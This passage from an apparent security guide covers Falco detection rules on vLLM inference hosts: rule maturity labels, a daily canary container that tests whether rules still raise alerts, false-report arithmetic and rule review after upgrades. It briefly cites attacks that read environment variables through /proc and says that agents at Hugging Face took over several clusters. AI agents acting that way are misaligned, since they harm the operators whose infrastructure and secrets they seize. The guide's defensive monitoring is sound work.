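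A new rule may therefore stay outside the standard installation for a long time, even if it covers a common attack. Falco advises teams to begin with the stable rules and add others once false alarms are low and performance is acceptable. On an inference host, however, an incubating rule may matter more than a stable one. For example, the rule that detects reads of environment variables through `/proc` is still incubating, though it covers the method used at Hugging Face and in Microsoft's LiteLLM case.

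The company could use the same labels for its own rules. A rule would be labeled "sandbox" until it passed the test plan, "incubating" while it ran silently, and "stable" once staff received its alerts from every host.

### Finding a rule that has gone silent

Scheduled test events can reveal a silent rule. Once a day, each of the company's hosts could start a small container from the inference image, with this command:

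```
python3 /opt/canary.py vllm serve
```

The script loads no model. It ignores the last two words of its command line, `vllm serve`, starts a shell that prints a test number, and exits. The shell rule should match because those words appear in the command line of one of the shell's ancestors. The alert store checks for an alert with that number from every host within five minutes and notifies staff only if one is missing. It should accept only that exact alert as a test result, because discarding every alert that contains the script's name would create a broad exception to the rule.

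Because the test starts on the host, it covers the monitor, the rule and the delivery of the alert, so it would detect a monitor that had stopped running. According to the release notes for Falco 0.44, an earlier fault in Falco's container plugin repeatedly crashed Falco on Kubernetes machines with containerd 2.3.0. The kernel component from Falco 0.43 doesn't work with 0.44, so an operator has to replace Falco and its kernel component together.

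A working rule can fail a test because the host lost the event. If every host lost 2% of its events, the most that Falco's guide accepts on the busiest servers, about four of the 200 daily tests would fail this way. Repeating each failed test a few minutes later reduces this to 0.02² × 200, or 0.08 a day, about one false report every 12 days. This assumes the two losses are independent, so the second test should not run during the same model load.

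A weekly test would produce fewer reports, but a rule could stop raising alerts for up to a week before anyone noticed. The agents at Hugging Face took over several clusters in far less time.

The company also checks that the shell rule still fits the real server, which the daily test can't do because its script supplies the words `vllm serve` itself. The company logs the start of every process whose command begins with `vllm serve` and compares the log with Kubernetes's list of inference containers. If 60 of 200 containers have no such entry, the rule probably no longer covers the servers in them.

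### Reviewing rules after a server upgrade

Before each vLLM upgrade, the company can record a cold start of the new version and compare it with the recording from the old one. The comparison should cover the server's command line, the parent of each new program, the location of compilers, the cache paths and any new file that Python runs at start-up. The team then repeats the test plan, including the imitations, before the new image enters production. When upgrading Falco, the team should run the same tests with the old vLLM version, so that the Falco upgrade is the only possible cause of a failure.

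The team can also use the recording to look for exceptions that the company no longer needs. They replay it once for each exception, with that exception removed. If the rule still raises no alert, the cold start no longer depends on the exception, and its owner can consider deleting it. The owner should first read the documented reason for the exception, because one for a yearly certificate renewal would look unnecessary in every replay.
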